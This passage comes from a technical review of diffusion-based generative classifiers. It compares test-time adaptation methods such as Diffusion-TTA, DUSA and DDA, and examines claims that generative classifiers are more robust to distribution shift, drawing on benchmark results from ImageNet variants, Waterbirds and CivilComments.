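On ImageNet, ResNet-18 seems to end up copying DiT. It reaches 77.2% accuracy, close to the 77.5% that DiT scores when Diffusion Classifier uses it alone. But ConvNeXt-Tiny starts above DiT, at 81.9%, and still rises to 83.1%, which a copy of DiT could not do. The CLIP results also suggest that the classifier does more than copy the generator. On CIFAR-100, Stable Diffusion alone is 42.7% accurate, yet its feedback raises the largest CLIP model from 79.6% to 80.6%, although that is a gain of only five images.

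Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that the classifier's pretrained weights keep it from copying the generator. They tested parts of the method with ResNet-18 and DiT, using one image per class, and measured accuracy in per cent.

| What the program adapts | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.4 | 37.0 |
| Logits only, without a classifier | 71.8 | 31.0 |
| Logits only, averaged with ResNet-18's predictions | 72.6 | 36.5 |
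| ResNet-18, with DiT frozen | 73.0 | 38.0 |
| ResNet-18 and DiT | 78.2 | 42.6 |

The logits-only version has no classifier. It starts with equal scores for all labels and adjusts them for each image to reduce the noise-prediction error, so the answer comes from the generator alone. On ImageNet-R, its accuracy is six points lower than that of the unadapted ResNet-18. Yet adapting ResNet-18 with the same frozen generator raises its accuracy by one point, though that is only about two of the 200 images tested.

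When they started ResNet-18 from random weights instead, its accuracy on ImageNet was 0.7%. This confirms that the method needs a trained classifier. But it is weak evidence about copying, because a few updates could hardly train a network from scratch.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also write that averaging the two models' predictions brings little benefit. On ImageNet, however, the average reaches 72.6%, only 0.4 points below the adapted classifier with DiT frozen. The method clearly beats averaging there only when DiT adapts too, which adds another 5.2 points. They take this gain as a sign that the two models contribute different knowledge. The gain is still surprising, because a generator that can change its weights could also lower the error by fitting the classifier's wrong label. Their experiments don't explain why adapting DiT helps more than it harms.

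### A re-test and a cheaper successor

Mingjia Li, Shuang Li and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Exploring Structured Semantic Priors Underlying Diffusion Score for Test-time Adaptation* (2025). They were introducing a rival method, DUSA, which changes what the program mixes. Diffusion-TTA mixes the label embeddings and asks for one noise prediction. DUSA asks for a separate prediction under each label and mixes those:

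$$\epsilon\approx\sum_j y_j\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\ell_j,t)$$

In the two-breed example, the program runs the diffusion model once for each breed and adds 0.6 times the Samoyed prediction to 0.4 times the Great Pyrenees prediction. It then adjusts the classifier to bring this sum closer to the true noise.

This has a firmer mathematical basis. When the label is unknown, the best prediction of the noise is the average of the best predictions under each label, weighted by each label's probability. Diffusion models learn from one label at a time, and no comparable rule determines what they should predict for an embedding that is 60% Samoyed. The averaging rule holds at every timestep, so DUSA needs only one, t = 100, and doesn't have to estimate the ELBO. DUSA still makes one approximation, which is to use the classifier's label probabilities for the clean image instead of the label probabilities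 given the noisy image.

Making a separate prediction for each label means that computation again grows with the number of labels. DUSA limits this by using only six labels per image: the four the classifier rates highest and two drawn at random from the rest. It takes about 0.11 seconds per image on an Nvidia A6000. Much of the time saved comes from making six noise predictions per image, compared with 900 in the original Diffusion-TTA settings.

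The re-test covers all 15 types of damage in ImageNet-C at the highest severity, again with online adaptation to one type at a time. It includes EATA, a refinement of TENT that skips images with unreliable or redundant predictions and penalises changes to weights that mattered for the original task. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Classifier | Unadapted | TENT | EATA | Diffusion-TTA | DUSA |
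|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.4 | 29.1 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 39.8 | 50.8 | 60.9 | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 50.5 | 49.9 | 53.4 | 61.1 | 66.2 |

The re-test confirms that feedback from a generator helps. But on ViT-B/16, Diffusion-TTA scores lower than EATA, which doesn't need to run a generator. TENT can also fail worse than the averages show, and on snow it lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy from 36.4% to 4.6%.

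Mingjia Li and colleagues gave Diffusion-TTA six timesteps per image instead of the original 180, so that both methods used the same amount of computation. They combined 64 images for each update, so each update still used 384 noise predictions. The comparison is fair for equal computation, but it doesn't show what Diffusion-TTA could achieve with all 180 timesteps. Their ResNet-50 also uses a different type of normalisation from the earlier one. Diffusion-TTA raised this classifier's accuracy on contrast from 36.3% to 45.6%, so the earlier failure on contrast doesn't apply to every ResNet-50.

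They also ran ConvNeXt-Large through the 15 types of damage in sequence without resetting it. Diffusion-TTA averaged 60.4%, ahead of EATA at 58.3% but well behind DUSA at 67.7%. Updates that suit one kind of damage can evidently reduce accuracy on another. Diffusion-TTA did worst near the end of the sequence, scoring 37.3% on elastic distortion, compared with 62.0% when it adapted to that distortion alone. On JPEG compression it fell below the unadapted classifier.

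### Changing the image instead of the classifier

Another group of methods leaves the classifier unchanged and uses the diffusion model to clean up the test image. In *Back to the Source*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present DDA, which adds some noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model trained only on clean images. At each step, DDA pulls the result towards the coarse structure of the original to preserve the object. The classifier labels both the original and the cleaned image, and DDA averages the predictions. On ImageNet-C, this raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 18.7% to 29.7% and of ConvNeXt-Tiny from 39.3% to 44.2%. Since no weights change, the order of the images doesn't matter and errors can't build up from one image to the next.

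How well this works depends heavily on the type of damage. In *SteeringTTA* (2025), Yu, Oh and colleagues re-tested DDA with ResNet-50 on 500 images per type of damage. On Gaussian noise, DDA raised accuracy from 5.2% to 50.4%, whereas Diffusion-TTA, even with online updates, had raised a ResNet-50's accuracy only from 6.3% to 19.0%. On fog, DDA lowered accuracy from 21.4% to 18.6%, while Diffusion-TTA raised it from 25.2% to 43.2%. The test samples differ, but the gaps are large. A diffusion model is well suited to removing noise, but fog and frost change the coarse structure that DDA tries to keep. In one example, DDA strengthened the frost on a picture of a salamander, which led the classifier to label it a spider web.

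Yu and colleagues' own method runs four repairs in parallel and favours those that the classifier assigns to labels it already found plausible. This raised the average only from 31.07% to 31.57%, and even using the true label to guide it gave just 33.45%. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Everything to the Synthetic*, point out that repaired images look like a diffusion model's output, which still differs from the photographs the classifier was trained on, so they also adapt the classifier to synthetic images.

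### Later uses of the feedback

The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) groups Diffusion-TTA with RLCF, which gets its feedback from CLIP, a model that is not a generator. RLCF uses CLIP's score for how well an image matches a text as a reward. Drift-TTA, the method in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026), uses no diffusion model and avoids optimising the classifier's weights during testing. It trains small add-on matrices in advance, and its online version adjusts only how strongly each of them acts.

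The methods now closest to Diffusion-TTA are ones that improve CLIP's image encoder. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) describes several. One of them, DIVA, conditions a diffusion model on the encoder's output and uses the reconstruction to refine the encoder, so that it captures more visual detail. That output describes the whole picture, whereas Diffusion-TTA conditions on a mixture of labels. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) objects that such methods often overemphasise fine detail and neglect what distinguishes classes, much as Hinton had warned about generative models of digits.

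## Do generative classifiers hold up better under distribution shift?

High accuracy on unusual images doesn't by itself make a classifier robust, because a model that is better at everything will also be better at those. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models and found that accuracy on ordinary test images predicts accuracy under shift very closely. They therefore defined effective robustness as a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy one would expect from its ordinary score:

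$$\rho=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

The prediction β comes from 78 standard models trained only on ImageNet, without special measures for robustness. Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fit a straight line through the 78 points. If the line predicts 60% for a new model that scores 65%, its effective robustness is 5 percentage points. A model above the line may still be a poor choice, because a change can lower its accuracy on both the original and shifted test sets and still leave it above the line.

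On new, unedited photographs, very few techniques lifted models above the line. The main exception was training on far more varied data, and even that helped only slightly. A ResNet trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 gained 2.1 points.

### The 2023 result on ImageNet-A

Li and colleagues used DiT as a Diffusion Classifier, compared it with ResNets and ViTs trained on ImageNet, and reported an effective robustness of 15 to 25 points on ImageNet-A. The figures are accuracies in per cent, with DiT at two image sizes.

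| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, 512 pixels | 79.1 | 30.2 | 66.7 | 33.9 |
| DiT, 256 pixels | 77.5 | 20.0 | 64.6 | 32.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2 | 20.8 | 69.6 | 39.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 80.4 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 36.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 77.9 | 11.9 | 64.4 | 32.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7 | 4.7 | 65.5 | 39.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 63.2 | 36.4 |

At 512 pixels, DiT beats ViT-B/16 by 9.4 points on ImageNet-A, although it is less accurate on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found no such advantage on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. On ObjectNet, ResNet-50 beats DiT at both image sizes despite scoring lower on ImageNet.

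DiT's gain on ImageNet-A depends on which classifier it is compared with. At 256 pixels, DiT is about as accurate on ImageNet as ResNet-101 and ViT-L/32. On ImageNet-A, it beats ResNet-101 by 15.3 points but ViT-L/32 by only 8.1. ViT-L/32 is the closer match in architecture, since it and DiT are both transformers.

The way Hendrycks and colleagues chose the images may explain part of the lead. They kept only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified and, according to *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), removed any for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This left 7,500 images.

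This selection favours models whose mistakes differ from ResNet-50's. Suppose two equally robust classifiers are each right on 75% of a large pool of photographs, and we keep only the photographs that the first gets wrong. The second scores 75% on these if the two make mistakes independently, and 0% if they make the same ones.

Li and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues found that models other than ResNet-50 also reliably misclassify the images. But the explanation fits the absence of any advantage on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which weren't filtered this way.

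Increasing the image size from 256 to 512 pixels also adds 1.6 points to DiT's accuracy on ImageNet and 10.2 on ImageNet-A. The paper gives only one score for each ResNet and ViT, so it doesn't show how much they would gain from larger images.

Part of DiT may also have been trained on images from outside ImageNet. DiT works on compressed images, and the autoencoder that compresses them came from Stable Diffusion. Li and colleagues don't say what data it was trained on. An autoencoder needs no labels, so any extra images would not have taught it the classes, but they could have helped it represent unusual photographs.

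### The argument from shortcuts

Li and Pathak returned to the question with Ananya Kumar in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. Once a discriminative model has learned a shortcut, such as labelling men "not blond" in CelebA, it has little error left to learn from and can memorise the few exceptions. A generative model keeps learning from every portrait because it can always improve its prediction of the image, including the hair.

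A classifier that learns about the hair won't necessarily rely on it. Li, Kumar and Pathak also hypothesise that generative classifiers give most weight to the features that agree with the label most consistently.

Besides CelebA and the tissue images of Camelyon17, they tested on three other benchmarks. Waterbirds shows water birds and land birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. FMoW contains satellite images that vary by region and year. CivilComments contains online comments to classify as toxic or not. For the comments, they trained a language model that takes a label first and then predicts the text word by word. They chose the label that made the comment most probable.

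The table gives accuracy in per cent. Accuracy under shift is measured at the new hospital for Camelyon17 and on the worst-scoring group for the other datasets. "Corrected" is the best of three discriminative methods meant to counter shortcuts by giving more weight to difficult examples or rare classes.

| Benchmark | Ordinary, standard | Ordinary, generative | Shift, standard | Shift, corrected | Shift, generative |
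|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier does best under all five shifts, but its lead over the best discriminative method ranges from 46.5 points on Waterbirds to half a point on CelebA. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy is 8.1 points higher than the standard classifier's, but its ordinary accuracy is 10.8 points lower.

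Only some of these gains are effective robustness. On Waterbirds and FMoW, both kinds of classifier lie on the same trend line, so the generative model's higher ordinary accuracy predicts its better result under shift. The generative model lies above the line on CelebA and CivilComments, and perhaps on Camelyon17, where the results are noisy. Li, Kumar and Pathak also found it above the line on two more image benchmarks, Living-17 and Entity-30, with a much stronger effect on Entity-30.

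All the classifiers started from random weights, so none had an advantage from earlier training. This makes the comparison fairer but less realistic, because people usually start a ResNet from weights learned on ImageNet. When Li, Kumar and Pathak started a ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights on CelebA, it improved, but its effective robustness stayed well below the generative classifier's. They don't report the same test for Waterbirds, where the gap is largest.

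The generative image models contained one pretrained part, an autoencoder. To test its effect, Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced it with a simple method, trained only on the benchmark's own images, that summarises each block of 8 × 8 pixels in four numbers. Accuracy at the new hospital in Camelyon17 rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. The researchers conclude that pretraining has no consistent effect. That is true across the datasets, but on Waterbirds pretraining accounts for more than a third of the generative model's lead over the standard classifier.

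The best evidence for their explanation comes from CivilComments, where they trained the same network in three ways. Learning p(y|x) gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. Learning to predict the text too, without seeing the label first, gave 35.4%. Learning p(x|y) gave 61.4%. Modelling text therefore helped only when the network was given the label first. They also measured the gradient, the signal that changes the weights during training. For typical comments, it soon vanished in the discriminative model but grew slightly in the generative one.

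A classifier that models the whole input can still depend on the background. In experiments by Fathi and colleagues, changing the background texture hurt Stable Diffusion's performance more than OpenCLIP's.

### When each approach wins

To find out when to expect an advantage, Li, Kumar and Pathak made artificial data with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and three types of feature:

- a core feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ;
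- a shortcut feature, equal to yB in 90% of examples and −yB in the rest;
- about a thousand noise features unrelated to the class.

They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a generative method that models each class as a Gaussian distribution. With σ = 0.15, the core feature alone can separate the classes. Both methods had similar ordinary accuracy, but when the shortcut was wrong, logistic regression did much worse, while LDA did almost as well as when the shortcut was right. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands to stop relying on it.

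LDA relies on the core feature because that feature varies so little within each class. Given unlimited data, LDA's weight on each of these features is the difference between the two class means divided by the variance within a class. For the core feature this is 2/0.15², or about 89. For the shortcut with B = 1, the means are 0.8 and −0.8 and the variance is 0.36, so the weight is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4.

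If σ rises to 0.6, the core feature's weight falls to 2/0.36, or about 5.6, and the shortcut matters nearly as much. In the experiments with σ = 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

Li, Kumar and Pathak then varied the strength of the shortcut and the noise, using 32 training examples. When the noise features varied a lot, logistic regression overfitted to them, and LDA usually did better on both ordinary and shifted data. When they varied little, logistic regression did better on both. In between, logistic regression did better on ordinary data and LDA did better under shift.

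They compare Waterbirds and FMoW to the first case, CelebA and CivilComments to the last, and Camelyon17 to the boundary between them. But they based these comparisons on the benchmark results. They acknowledge that the quantities in the artificial data are hard to identify in real images or text, so a user can't yet use the analysis to choose a method in advance.

### A contrary result from generated images

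In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) found DiT less robust than discriminative models. They used Stable Diffusion 2.0 to generate pictures of 100 ImageNet classes and gradually strengthened one change at a time, such as snow or a cartoon style. They tested DiT on only those two of the benchmark's 14 changes because it was so slow.

DiT lost 10.6 points of accuracy on average. A ViT trained with labels lost 7 points, and a ViT that had first learned to fill in missing patches lost 5. DiT's disadvantage grew as the changes became stronger.

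The way Dünkel and colleagues scored the labels makes this result hard to interpret. They write that they used the absolute error because it performs best, but Li and colleagues had found the opposite with DiT in 2023. At 256 pixels, replacing the squared error with the absolute error lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 74.9% on ImageNet, from 32.1% to 24.7% on ObjectNet and from 20.0% to 9.7% on ImageNet-A. The absolute error had helped only on some datasets with Stable Diffusion.

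Since the absolute error lowered accuracy most on the harder images, it may have exaggerated DiT's drop in accuracy in *CNS-Bench*. The supplement mentions default settings and 256 pixels, which leaves some doubt about which error was used. Repeating the test with the squared error would show whether the choice of error mattered. Dünkel and colleagues also report the drop in accuracy rather than effective robustness, and their two shifts provide little evidence about new photographs.

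### Does the robustness come from denoising?

The generative image classifiers compared so far all learned by removing noise. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) instead tests a visual autoregressive model (VAR), which converts an image into 680 codes, arranged in levels from coarse to fine, and predicts each level from the coarser ones. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the likelihood of the codes under a label, so the classifier can score each label in one pass instead of using many draws of noise.

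To save time, the classifier narrows the labels to ten using the coarser levels, then to three using all the codes. It chooses among those three by combining the likelihoods of slightly altered versions of the image. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to make images less probable under wrong labels.

The result needs 89 times less computation than DiT, and its accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes is less than one percentage point lower. It still needs over a thousand times as much computation as a ResNet-50, which is more accurate. The table compares accuracy in per cent, mostly on 100 classes from each dataset.

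| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 92.1 | 84.8 | 44.6 | 50.3 | 37.0 | 6.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 91.9 | 83.9 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 30.4 | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.2 | 86.9 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 36.3 | 21.7 |
| DiT, 256 pixels | 90.3 | 80.6 | 38.3 | 53.7 | 29.4 | 16.2 |
| VAR | 89.3 | 79.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 10.0 |

The VAR classifier beats the ResNets on ImageNet-A but shows no general gain in robustness. DiT does well on ImageNet-Sketch but poorly on ImageNet-R, where even ResNet-18 scores higher, at 41.2%. Chen and colleagues infer from the difference between DiT and VAR on ImageNet-Sketch that DiT's robustness probably comes from denoising training rather than from the generative objective.

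This is a lot to conclude from one dataset. With ten images per class, DiT's lead over ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-Sketch amounts to about 17 images. MeanFlow, another generator that learns from noisy images, scored 50.3% on ImageNet but only 3.9% on ImageNet-Sketch. IBINN, a different type of generative classifier, had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy but scored 14.6% on the sketches. Denoising is evidently not enough by itself to make a classifier robust. It isn't always necessary either, since the language model that Li, Kumar and Pathak trained on CivilComments had effective robustness without denoising.

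Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested the effect of noise more directly. They used pictures with conflicting cues, such as a dog with the texture of a clock, and measured shape bias, which is the share of answers that match the shape among those that match either the shape or the texture. People average 96%. Imagen scored 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and an ordinary ResNet-50 21%.

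When Jaini and colleagues added diffusion-style noise to a ResNet-50's images in both training and testing, its shape bias rose to 78%. They suggest that noise hides fine texture and leaves the broad outline, but Parti, an autoregressive generator that involves no denoising, also had a high shape bias, at 92%. The noise lowered the ResNet-50's average accuracy on 17 sets of altered images from 56% to 43%. Adding noise only in training raised its shape bias to 57% and left accuracy almost unchanged, also at 57%, so a stronger preference for shape does not necessarily make a network more robust.

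On the same 17 sets, Imagen averaged 71% and Stable Diffusion 69%, close to human accuracy. CLIP also reached 71%, and ViT-22B, a very large discriminative model, reached 80%. These models differ in training data, size and image resolution, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of being generative. Li, Kumar and Pathak make a similar objection to the earlier results with large pretrained generators.

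### Shift and adversarial attack

Adversarial attacks differ from distribution shift because an attacker calculates small changes to an image that will make a particular classifier fail. Li, Kumar and Pathak cite several studies in which generative classifiers resist such attacks better, but they don't count this as evidence of robustness to shift. Taori and colleagues found that training against attacks gave effective robustness to small differences between video frames, though on average it lowered the ResNet-50s' accuracy on those frames. More generally, they found that resistance to artificial changes was at best a weak guide to performance on new photographs. Diffusion-TTA's largest gains came on digitally damaged images, so they too may not carry over to new photographs.
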